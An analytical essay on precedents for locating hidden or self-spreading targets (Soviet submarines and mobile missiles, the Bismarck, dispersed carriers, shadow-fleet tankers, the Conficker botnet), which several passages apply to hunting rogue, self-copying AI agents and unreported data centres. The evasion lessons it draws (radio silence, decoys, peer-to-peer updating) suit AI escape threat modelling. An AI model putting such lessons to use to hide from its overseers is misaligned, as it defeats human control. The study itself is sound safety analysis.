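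In the 1950s most analysts at RAND wrongly assumed that the US could not find Soviet bomber bases in such a large and closed country. American intelligence officers had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and from 1960 satellites photographed the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts with access to the secret material, complained that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. The episode is a good reason to be wary of outsiders' pessimism about a secret search, though the bases, unlike submarines, did not move.

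### How the US Navy followed submarines

The method relied on how sound travels through seawater. Sound moves quickly near the surface, slows as the water gets colder with depth, and speeds up again further down as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth at which they travel slowest, so they can stay trapped around that depth and travel very long distances with little loss. The US Navy put microphones on the seabed to listen to this "deep sound channel". The network, called SOSUS, could detect submarines hundreds of miles away.

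The SOSUS seabed network gave only a rough position, so the navy sent patrol aircraft or a quiet attack submarine to search the area. The attack submarine listened with its own sonar and followed the target, sometimes until the end of its patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again and direct the submarine back to it. The kill chain could therefore continue after a break in tracking, which was rarely possible in Iraq.

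Geography also helped the Americans. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so submarines from the main bases in the western Soviet Union had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the US. They got there through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans could concentrate their search. According to a history that Long and Green cite, American submarines followed Soviet ones so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970 alone.

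In the 1970s the Soviet navy introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the US from close to home. Deltas did not have to pass through the gap, Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them, and the water there was too shallow for the deep sound channel. The US Navy responded by trying to detect submarines as they left port, towing long lines of microphones nearer to Soviet waters, and developing sensors it could lay quickly as a temporary listening network. The public evidence on how well this worked is thinner. The Soviet Union, which had a spy ring inside the US Navy, seems to have taken the threat seriously.

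Intercepted communications provided information that sonar could not. American submarines reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which revealed tactics, maintenance problems and the timing of patrols. Intelligence centres combined all of this into a daily report on where each submarine was. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number, knew which were in port, and had attack submarines following those at sea.

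### The evidence on mobile missiles

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile mounted on a truck. That July, a presidential directive ordered the US military to develop, "on an urgent basis", a way to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the standard was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force.

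Long and Green describe two ways radio signals could have helped locate mobile missiles. If several receivers pick up the same transmission, analysts can calculate where it came from, although satellites alone would narrow it down only to an area several kilometres across. Analysts can also listen to what the crews say. A missile truck usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and guards, and their crews need to talk to each other and to headquarters. If a crew regularly reports reaching "location XYZ" and analysts match that name to a forest clearing, the next such report reveals the missile's exact position.

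Satellite pictures could help find SS-25 missiles because each missile and its truck together weighed more than 100 tons and could use only some roads. Over the years, analysts could learn where the convoys went, where they stopped and which areas to ignore. They would then need only a little new information to guess where a launcher was.

It is much less clear how far this succeeded. Censors removed the NSA history's entire two-page account of the agency's work against mobile missiles. The historian Matthew Aid writes that the NSA intercepted communications from the rail-mobile SS-24 and from the SS-20, a shorter-range missile. A Russian officer wrote in 1993 that American satellites had located the SS-24 trains through their radio signals, but he relied on Western press reports, so his article is not independent confirmation. Long and Green infer that the same techniques would probably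 have worked against the SS-25.

Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to how often they use words such as "likely" and "could have". That objection is fair for the mobile missiles but weaker for the submarines, where the evidence includes collisions, a detailed account of the method and a fleet commander's recollection, although much of the intelligence contribution is still secret.

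The US also spent heavily on a stealthy drone meant to fly over the Soviet Union and watch the launchers continuously. It cancelled the project when the Cold War ended, before the drone entered service. Officials would have had less reason to fund such an ambitious aircraft if intercepted signals had already let them track the launchers reliably and continuously.

### What made the tracking possible

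The Americans had decades to learn. The US Navy opened an intelligence office at NSA headquarters in 1957, nearly 30 years before the period Jeremiah described, and Long and Green stress that analysts need a long time to work out a force's routines. The Americans also had a very large budget and one main opponent, whose submarines they could study class by class.

The submarines also had to leave from known bases and return to them, so searchers regularly got a new chance to detect them, however well they hid at sea. The mobile missiles had bases too. Rogue AI agents need not have anything like a home port, and searchers might have weeks rather than decades to study them. Unreported data centres would be more like the Soviet bases.

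Some of these advantages depended on the opponent's choices. Long and Green think the 1991 Scud hunt is a poor guide to finding nuclear missiles, partly because nobody had studied the Iraqi force in advance and its crews used cables and couriers instead of radio. They argue that a government would be reluctant to rely on cables and couriers for a nuclear force because contact with its missiles would be slow and unreliable. That seems right, but a government that believed its radios were revealing its missiles' locations might accept those drawbacks.

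### The argument that hiding is getting harder

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more broadly that computers have undermined two ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) summarizes their longer article in that journal.

Hardening means putting missiles in reinforced silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying one, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. At the 2017 rate, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently, firing one at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact on average, and firing two at each would leave about two. A country that fears such an attack has more reason to put its missiles on trucks or submarines, where its security depends on concealment.

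Lieber and Press think concealment is weakening too, because the US has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors and can process their data much faster. Long and Green give examples. The RQ-170, a stealth drone, flew undetected over Pakistan and Iran, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. In Iraq, the US combined signals picked up on the ground, in the air and in space to locate phones in real time. Ground sensors are now small enough to disguise as rocks.

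Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, makes a similar argument about combining sensors, and doubts that any single technology would be enough. In the Cold War, satellite passes and agent reports were infrequent. Drones, hacked computers, security cameras and phone tracking could now observe the same target repeatedly, with AI directing the sensors and combining the results.

These are mostly arguments about what the technology should make possible. The 2026 campaign against Iran's launchers tested some of it in practice, with results that were better than in 1991 but far from complete. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the general trend but thinks readers could overestimate how vulnerable the weapons are. Current submarine capabilities are secret, so Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data, which cannot establish how easy submarines are to find now. They also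 analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledged in a footnote that the results do not transfer directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

### What a radar satellite can see

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land only about 30% of the time, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Radar works at night and through cloud. It can make detailed images of stationary objects, or it can detect moving ones, whose motion towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the reflected signal.

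In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles. The system could have imaged a given area 20 to 40% of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67% of the time. Building it would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion, and running it for 20 years about as much again. The US would have needed 88 satellites to raise the imaging coverage to 75%.

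In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese arms-control scholar Li (2007) asked whether 21 such satellites could follow the DF-31, a Chinese missile carried on a truck about 18 metres long. Li's assumptions favoured the radar more than the budget office's did, with satellites covering any given point about 96% of the time. Each satellite orbits every 105 minutes and can see a point on the ground for up to 13 minutes if nothing blocks its view.

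On a real road, something often blocks the radar's view of the truck. In one of Li's examples, the truck drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, which hide it whenever the satellite is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also has a blind spot directly below it, so it cannot detect the truck when the satellite is more than 70 degrees above the horizon.

Suppose the road has buildings like this on both sides, and a satellite crosses it at right angles, directly over the truck. By Li's geometry, the satellite would see the truck for just under a minute on each side of the blind spot, or about 15% of the pass. If the 21 satellites fly in three rings of seven, the next one in that ring arrives 15 minutes later. Between the two, the truck is out of sight for about 11 and a half minutes, unless a satellite from another ring is high enough in the sky to see it. At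 20 km/h, Li's assumed speed, the truck could travel nearly 4 km in that time.

On an empty road the searcher could probably find the truck again, because at China's average road density when Li was writing, only about 8 km of road would lie within that distance. Telling which truck it is would be harder, especially with junctions and heavy traffic. The radar also loses a vehicle driving at right angles to the line of sight, because the vehicle is then moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. This can happen at almost every turn. Li calculates that a truck on a steady course could disappear in this way for 36 to 100 seconds.

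China could make tracking harder still by covering the launcher with flat panels that deflect radar. Cutting the launcher's radar reflection to a fiftieth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200, and cutting it to a thousandth, the theoretical limit, would raise it to 2,139. Li concludes that the competition does not favour the US. Long and Green reply that he considers only radar satellites and leaves out drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals.

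Satellites have also become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has built small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with the $1 billion estimated in the 2007 study for each additional satellite. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite surveys about a hundredth of the area that a large one would, so the cost per area surveyed is between half as much and the same, ignoring inflation. But a hundred small satellites can observe a place from many more directions than one large one, which helps with both gaps in coverage and buildings that block the view. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. That many satellites seemed absurd in 2007, but SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communications satellites by April 2024.

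A satellite in a much higher orbit can stay over the same region, which avoids the revisit problem. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that a Chinese radar satellite 35,800 km up had tracked a moving oil tanker about 340 metres long, but picking out a launcher in traffic is much harder.

More satellites do not help much if the target looks like everything around it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would fit inside what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even the best satellite images could not have distinguished this lorry from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. They also think that setting up hundreds of decoy radio transmitters for every real one would be fairly simple and cheap.

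### Quieter submarines

Radar satellites are even less useful against submarines. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 cm at the surface, which a satellite might detect if it already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Searchers therefore still depend heavily on sound, and submarines can be made quieter.

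Making a submarine quieter reduces the area over which each listening device can detect it. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a submarine that emits a hundredth as much sound power can be heard only a tenth as far away, so each device covers a hundredth of the area. Building quieter submarines is expensive, but an existing one can often reduce its noise by slowing down. Better microphones and computers make submarines easier to detect, and the public evidence does not show whether detection or quieting is ahead.

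### Tracking in peacetime and destroying everything at once

A navy that loses track of a submarine in peacetime can look for it again the next day, but a disarming strike allows no second attempt because any weapon that survives can be used in retaliation. The attacker must know where all the targets are at the same moment and destroy them before they move or fire.

Small gaps in tracking add up, as they do in finding every copy of a model. A navy in contact with each of ten submarines 95% of the time, independently, would be in contact with all ten at once only about 60% of the time. Lieber and Press say that the US trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. That suggests Garwin was too confident, but it doesn't show that the US could have sunk them all before any of them launched.

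The standard for mobile missiles was lower from the start. Destroying 50 to 75% of the force would have left enough missiles to retaliate, so the official aim was only to limit the damage of a nuclear war.

Attacking moving targets also takes many weapons. Li considers a launcher driving at 40 km/h while an American missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. The attacker has to hit every stretch of road the launcher could have reached, which takes about eight 100-kiloton warheads at China's average road density and 16 where the network is very dense. For 20 launchers that is 160 to 320 warheads, and the US had 1,632 of that type on its submarines. Li concludes that driving around would not save such a small force if the Americans knew where the launchers had started, so the launchers would have to stay hidden.

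Any delay before the missile's launch increases the number of warheads needed, because the area the launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time. A 1988 analysis found that the US could cut the time needed to retarget ten of its land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes. Adding 12 minutes to Li's 14 would raise the number of warheads from eight per launcher to about 28, or some 560 for all 20 launchers. Sending the missile an updated target position in flight would avoid this, but Fetter and Sankaran say the US has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive one, for fear that an enemy could interfere.

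An attack without warning would be easier in one respect. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so the attacker would mainly have to find the few submarines at sea. In a crisis the launchers would probably disperse. Bracken says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody has been able to practise tracking a fully dispersed force. Fetter and Sankaran add that countries may keep some of their decoys and other countermeasures out of peacetime exercises. Years spent learning a force's peacetime routines might therefore be less useful in a crisis.

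## Ships that hide at sea

A surface ship is large, metal and easy for radar to detect, so it cannot hide the way a submarine does. Its crew can still use the ocean's size to avoid being found, keep the radios silent, or make the ship look like the thousands of others around it. Searchers have become much better at defeating these methods since the Second World War, but today a navy sometimes has to release a suspect ship even after finding it, identifying it and boarding it with armed men.

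### The search for the Bismarck

On 24 May 1941 the German battleship Bismarck sank HMS Hood, the largest warship in the Royal Navy, between Iceland and Greenland, and headed into the Atlantic. Two British cruisers followed it. One of them, Suffolk, was zigzagging to avoid submarines and lost radar contact at the far end of each zigzag. At 03:06 on 25 May it lost contact and did not regain it on the next turn, because Bismarck had turned away and was circling behind its pursuers.

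The British did not positively identify the ship again for more than 31 hours. At 20 knots, it could have travelled about 630 nautical miles in that time. If it could have gone in any direction, the search area would have grown to over 4 million km², more than 50 times the size of the desert where the coalition hunted Iraq's launchers.

Admiral John Tovey, who commanded the British fleet, described the search for Bismarck in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1947). His ships and aircraft covered the south, the west and the north-west, which left the sector between north and south-east unwatched. Bismarck escaped through it, passing about 100 miles behind Tovey's flagship, 50 miles from another battleship and 45 from a cruiser. Tovey considered sending up the flagship's small seaplane to look behind him, but the sea was so rough that he would almost certainly have lost the aircraft,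 and he did not want to stop to pick up its crew with submarines about. Later analysis showed that the seaplane might have found Bismarck.

The Germans then gave the British a second chance by using the radio. According to the website Hear Myself Talk History, Bismarck's admiral, Günther Lütjens, could still detect faint British radar pulses and did not realise he had escaped. This is plausible, because radar relies on an echo that has to travel back from the ship, so a ship can pick up the pulses from beyond the radar's range. Listening stations in Britain measured the direction of the German signals, and the Admiralty in London passed these bearings to Tovey, whose staff plotted the ship's position too far north. Tovey concluded that Bismarck was returning to the North Sea, told the whole fleet so, and turned north-east. The Admiralty later sent a position showing that the ship was heading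 for France and was about 100 miles ahead of him.

It is unclear how much codebreaking contributed to finding Bismarck. *1941*, a short account by Teare for Britain's Military Intelligence Museum, gives most of the credit to one message. A German air force general in Athens had a relative on board and asked Berlin where the ship was going. The reply named Brest and was sent in a version of the Enigma cipher that the British could read, unlike the German navy's. Teare says the British had expected the ship to make for Norway until then. But a Coastal Command report in The London Gazette describes flying boats that took off at 13:45 on 25 May to cover both Norway and the French ports, so somebody was already taking France seriously by early afternoon. The message may have confirmed a suspicion rather than created one, since Bismarck was trailing oil and needed a port, which were good reasons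 to suspect France.

Once the British knew Bismarck's likely destination, they could put aircraft across its route and wait instead of searching the whole area. The US Navy later did the same with Soviet submarines in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. On the morning of 26 May, two Catalina flying boats began patrolling lines across Bismarck's expected track. The head of Coastal Command had used his own judgement to move the southern line further south than the general estimate suggested, and the aircraft on that line sighted the ship at 10:30.

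The aircraft lost the ship again 15 minutes later, after its crew accidentally flew out of cloud almost directly above Bismarck, whose guns put holes in the aircraft. Flying boats regained and lost contact several more times over the next 18 hours. The American pilot aboard the first flying boat wrote in a report held by the Navy Department Library that there were obviously two German warships sailing together, but Bismarck's only companion had left it two days earlier.

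In another case of mistaken identity that afternoon, torpedo bombers from the aircraft carrier Ark Royal attacked a British cruiser. Three crews realised that the target was friendly and held their torpedoes, according to Vice-Admiral James Somerville's despatch, printed in The Gazette. A second strike that evening jammed Bismarck's rudder, and the British fleet sank it the next morning. The British could recover from their mistakes because Bismarck still had hundreds of miles to go and they had enough ships and aircraft to try again.

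### How long aircraft carriers stayed unfound

In the mid-1950s, US Navy carriers in the Mediterranean were supposed to launch nuclear strikes if war broke out with the Soviet Union, but planners expected them to survive less than two hours. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Angevine, 2011) describes how an officer, Jeremiah Denton, and an analyst, Ralph Beatty, tried to extend that time by making the carriers hard to pick out.

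A carrier normally sailed at the centre of a ring of escorts, a pattern that was unmistakable on radar. Denton and Beatty proposed sending the escorts away, spreading the fleet out among merchant ships, and keeping radios and radars off as much as possible. They called the idea Haystack. The navy tested it in three main exercises between January and April 1957, with American aircraft and submarines hunting two carriers each time.

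In the first exercise, the carriers launched 30 to 35 simulated atomic strikes a day before the hunters "attacked" them. But one carrier's destroyers were still within ten miles when the exercise began, and an aircraft found the carrier within five minutes. The hunters located the other carrier through the radar of a patrol plane circling it. In the second exercise, the destroyers stayed further from the carriers, and some paired up with other ships to imitate carriers. Eight attacking groups detected 13 possible military targets, but only one identified a carrier. Three went after a decoy group built around a cruiser, and two attacked oil tankers.

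The third exercise went worse for the carriers. They had to fly aircraft at night and guide them home with a radio beacon. The hunters picked up one carrier's beacon soon after the start and followed that ship almost continuously. They found the other by eye at 07:14 on the second day and tracked it from then on, but did not successfully attack it until 15:01.

Across the three exercises, all but one of the carriers lasted at least eight hours, and half lasted more than 15. These figures measure the time until a successful attack, which could come long after detection, so they somewhat overstate how long the carriers stayed hidden. The second exercise ended after 17 hours, so the best-hidden ships might have lasted longer than the figures show. Eight hours was enough for the navy to strike the Soviet bombers' airfields.

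Nuclear submarines with long-range missiles made the problem harder in the 1960s, and the navy ran a new series of experiments called UPTIDE. A submarine relies mostly on sound to recognise a distant ship, so the carriers moved slowly enough to keep their propellers quiet, while escorts and floating devices imitated the noise of a carrier.

| UPTIDE experiment | What the carrier did | Result |
|---|---|---|
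| First phase, 1969 | Conventional tactics | Survived nine hours on average |
| 2-B | Dispersal, quiet running, escorts as decoys | Unidentified for seven days |
| 2-C | The same, plus a device imitating ship noises | Undetected for 87 hours |
| 2-D | The same, with seven devices | Identity masked for 93 hours |
| 2-E | UPTIDE tactics | Undetected for 140 hours |
| 2-E, last day | Conventional tactics again | Targeted within four and a half hours |

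The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the carrier and the submarines were the same. This is only one trial, and the submarine crews may have learned something during the week. Across the whole second phase, though, the submarines fired 56 simulated missiles in nearly 650 hours, and fewer than a third were aimed well enough to find the carrier. In the first phase, they fired 78 in 144 hours, and 87% were aimed well enough. The number of well-aimed missiles per hour therefore fell by a factor of about 16.

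All of this happened in exercises in which the navy tested its own ideas against its own crews. The results don't necessarily overstate how well a carrier can hide, since the hunters knew that one was there and roughly where to look. Solomon (2013) also writes that the US Navy repeatedly showed during the Cold War that radio silence could defeat, or at least severely limit, the Soviet Union's real ocean surveillance system.

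Hiding made the fleet harder to command. Ships passed messages by flag, signal lamp and helicopter. In one later UPTIDE experiment, urgent operational messages took between ten minutes and more than five hours to arrive, and commanders of outlying ships often did not know what the rest of the fleet was doing. A group of rogue AI agents that cut its communications to avoid detection would probably also find it harder to coordinate, although agents that could work alone for long periods would be less affected.

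### Matching radar images to transponder records

Large commercial ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed by radio. The system, called AIS, helps ships avoid collisions, and anyone with a receiver can record the messages. A crew that wants to hide can switch the transponder off, or make it broadcast a false position or another ship's identity. A radar satellite can still detect the ship by the echo from its hull.

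*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma, Raynor and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to estimate how much shipping the public records miss. The study combined transponder data with images that European radar and optical satellites took between 2017 and 2021. Global Fishing Watch, which led the work, puts the images at 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) in *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space*. Neural networks detected objects in the images and sorted them into fishing vessels, other vessels and fixed structures such as oil platforms.

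Analysts then pair each vessel in an image with a transponder. Ships rarely broadcast at the exact moment a satellite passes, so analysts have to estimate each ship's position from its messages before and after the image. If a ship travelling at 12 knots last reported ten minutes before the image, it could have moved up to 3.7 km. On an empty sea only one echo is likely to fit, but in a busy strait several may. Any echo left without a transponder is a vessel that the public system did not track. A transponder position without an echo may be false.

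The study found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, and much of this untracked fishing took place around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. For transport and energy vessels, 21 to 30% of activity was missing from public tracking. According to a news report reposted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, the study's images covered about 15% of the ocean's surface, where more than three quarters of industrial activity takes place. On average, about 63,000 ships were afloat at any moment.

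The three quarters of fishing vessels missing from the public record are not all breaking the law. Many have no legal duty to carry a transponder, some governments track their fleets through private systems, and receivers miss some messages. Absence is therefore normal for a fishing boat, and an investigator can infer little from it. It is more suspicious for a large tanker, which is required to broadcast, but the radar image still shows only the ship's position, approximate size and perhaps type. To identify the ship, an investigator needs something else, such as a clear photograph, port records or a source in the shipping industry.

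The satellites used in the study photograph a given stretch of sea every few days at best, so they are better suited to estimating traffic volume than to following one ship. The study also left out 85% of the sea, including the mid-ocean, so a ship there would not have appeared in its data.

The method works because the crew controls the transponder but not the radar. Someone hiding a data centre might likewise leave it off an official declaration but be unable to remove it from the electricity company's records. Comparing the declaration with those records could give inspectors an address. They would still need the right to enter and would have to find out what was running there.

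### Sanctioned tankers that keep sailing

Western governments have tried to limit Russia's oil revenue since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has responded by using a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers with obscure owners, which operate largely outside Western insurance and finance. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports that by December 2026 Britain had sanctioned 655 of the ships and the EU 677, with many presumably on both lists, and that experts believed hundreds more were sailing.

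Governments have stopped far fewer ships. EU Insider counts more than a dozen tankers seized in 2026, about 2% of the EU list. Boardings are also rare. The French foreign minister said at a conference in Paris on 4 December that France had boarded six shadow-fleet ships in the past year, according to ABC News' *European leaders meet in Paris to take aim at Russia's shadow fleet* (2026).

The law of the sea explains a large part of the gap. Every ship is supposed to be registered in a country, whose flag it flies, and on the high seas a foreign warship generally needs that country's consent to board. European navies have been using an exception in Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets a warship check a vessel's nationality if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has none or is flying a false flag (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow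 Fleet Tanker*, 2026). The UN's shipping agency has identified 587 vessels of all kinds under false flags, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026).

The same article shows how little a successful search can achieve. On 1 December 2026, acting on information from maritime authorities and the shipping industry, Spanish naval forces boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea. The ship was already under sanctions. The boarding party photographed its papers, and after further checks the EU mission confirmed that it had no valid flag. The forces then let the ship sail on, because Article 110 allowed them to verify its nationality but not automatically to seize it for breaching sanctions. The boarding may still have been useful, since the evidence could support further sanctions or action by officials at the ship's next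 port.

States can seize tankers in other circumstances. In June, British marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* describes this as the first British seizure of a shadow fleet tanker. ABC News' *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026) reports that France released another tanker in February after a penalty of several million euros. Similar tankers can therefore be treated differently depending on where a navy meets them and which country's courts become involved.

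The boardings have probably changed how the tankers operate. September was the third month in a row in which no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil, according to data from the shipping analysts Windward, summarised in FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). But the trade continued, because many of the ships moved to the Russian flag. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026) reports that researchers at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that did so between January 2025 and June 2026, or about six a month. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) separately counts another 86 shadow-fleet ships that switched from July to early October, or more than 25 a month.

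A tanker that joins the Russian register becomes easier to identify but harder to stop. It has a genuine nationality, so a navy has no false flag to investigate, and Russia will not consent to a boarding on the high seas. Russian warships have also begun to escort some of the tankers. European navies could easily overpower a tanker's crew, but their governments would risk a clash with a nuclear-armed state. More satellites or better matching software would not make these tankers easier to stop.

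Russia's oil exports have so far held up. Sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of its seaborne crude in September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), while Windward's figure for all sanctioned vessels was 63%. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that Russia's fossil fuel revenue in October was the highest since December 2022, at €754 million a day. Most of the hundreds of sanctioned ships were therefore still able to trade. The sanctions may still have had some effect, since revenue depends on prices as well as volume, and each voyage may have become more expensive.

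Politics causes some of the delay, even where the law allows action. At the Paris conference, a group of governments promised to board and inspect ships more often, within existing international law. Germany signed the statement, and much of the traffic from Russia's Baltic ports passes close to German waters. But EU Insider reports that two German ministries were blocking each other over which of them should do what.

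## Botnets and worms: hunting software that has spread

Malicious software is the closest precedent for an AI agent that copies itself. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. A botnet is a group of infected computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Investigators have often cut botnets off from their operators. Removing the software from every machine has proved much harder, and some botnets have come back within a year.

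### How a botnet works and how investigators take it down

In a simple botnet, each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a control server for instructions. The operators use the bots to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic, or rent them to other criminals. The operators depend on a supply of badly protected computers, on companies that host their servers, and on the domain names (such as example.com) that the bots use to find those servers. If the bots cannot reach a control server, the operators lose control of them, but the software stays on the machines.

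Operators can make this link harder to cut by having the bots calculate a new list of domain names every day. They can also build a peer-to-peer botnet, in which the bots pass orders and software to each other without a central server.

To take down a botnet, investigators first map it. Researchers set up computers called honeypots for malware to attack, then analyse the copies they catch to learn which servers the bots contact for commands. In a peer-to-peer botnet, they can request one bot's list of other bots, then request the lists those bots hold, and so on. Where there are control servers, police then seize them or hosting companies disconnect them. The organisations that run the domain name system can also redirect the botnet's domains to a "sinkhole", a server that investigators control. The bots then connect to the sinkhole, and its logs show roughly how many there are and where.

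Sometimes investigators can use a botnet's own controls to remove it. In the 2023 operation against Qakbot, a botnet that helped criminals install ransomware, the FBI identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected. Courthouse News reports that the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The FBI did this under a search warrant, since it was changing software on other people's machines. Where investigators cannot send such a command, somebody has to reach the owners, usually through their internet providers, and persuade them to clean up their computers.

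### Conficker

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, a worm called Conficker began infecting computers whose owners had not installed the fix. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that for most of 20 November, one research institute's sensors recorded break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected machines an hour, barely more than usual. By nine the next morning, the sensors were recording attempts from 115,000 machines an hour. Researchers discovered Conficker almost at once because it attacked any machine it could reach, including theirs.

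The owners of infected computers were much less likely to notice Conficker, because it used little computing power or bandwidth and did not slow their machines down much. Later versions also switched off Windows updates and antivirus programs.

Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author, whom nobody had publicly identified when the history was written, needed to register only one of those names. Researchers soon learned how to generate the lists in advance, but they had to block every name.

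They had recently seen this method fail. In late 2008 the security company FireEye registered domains before the operators of Srizbi, a large spam botnet, could do so, and this locked the operators out for about two weeks. FireEye then could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators regained control.

At the end of January 2009, people from Microsoft, security companies, universities and domain registries began working together to block Conficker's domains. They became known as the Conficker Working Group, and many worked unpaid at night and weekends. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, waived its registration fees, and China's registry agreed to block its share of the names. When the group went public on 12 February, it had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

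Some of the domain names that the infected machines calculated already belonged to innocent owners. Southwest Airlines owned one on the list for 13 March. Traffic from millions of infected machines could have brought down its website, so the airline redirected that name to one of the group's sinkholes. The group also took down a few legitimate sites by mistake and had to restore them.

In March the group missed two or three domains (the history gives both figures), which allowed the author to install a new version, Conficker C, on some of the machines. At 250 names a day, members had dealt with about 10,000 names since early February, so a success rate of at least 99.97% was not enough to stop the update. If the author exploits every miss, the group needs an error rate below about one in 870,000 names to have a 90% chance of getting through a full year without an update.

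Conficker C generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and other domain endings, and each machine tried 500 of them. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. Most cooperated, and the group had blocked every name by 1 April, when the new version began contacting the domains. The design also limited the author's reach. If each machine picked its 500 names at random, one unblocked domain would reach only about 1% of the machines that day, whereas with earlier versions it could reach every machine online.

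But Conficker C could also pass updates directly between infected machines. A week later the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software, and domain blocking could not have prevented it. The group had therefore stopped the author from controlling the older versions, which were on most of the infected machines, but not Conficker C.

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had succeeded in its main aim of preventing a major attack. The working group certainly made one harder, but the worm's author does not seem to have tried very hard to regain control, and the publicity may also have deterred them. The working group had to keep blocking domains every day for as long as infected machines remained, much as the US had to keep guarding the tunnel entrances it had blocked in Iran. Some national registries later stopped helping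 with Conficker C's domains.

### The machines that stayed infected

Members of the working group were much harsher about the clean-up, which some called a complete failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of sinkhole logs to measure how slowly the clean-up went.

The logs that Asghari and colleagues used contained 223 million internet addresses for 2009 alone, although the working group estimated at the end of that year that between five and 13 million computers were infected. Many home connections change address often (in Germany, typically every 24 hours), so one machine can appear under hundreds of addresses in a year. The researchers therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour, which misses machines that are switched off but shows the trend more accurately.

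In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group began blocking the domains and more than two years after Microsoft released the fix. Cutting off the author did not stop the worm from spreading, because it could spread without instructions.

After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million were still infected six years after the outbreak. At that rate, the number halves about every 18 months, and a million infected machines would take roughly 30 years to fall to one.

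Asghari and colleagues found that organised national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect on how fast Conficker declined. Six of the countries they studied had national centres that worked with internet providers to warn the owners of infected computers. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because the working group had already made it fairly harmless. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon infected again.

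Levels of technological development and software piracy explained 78% of the variation between countries in peak Conficker infection rates, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than those versions of Windows, so the owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than average to upgrade or replace them.

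### Emotet

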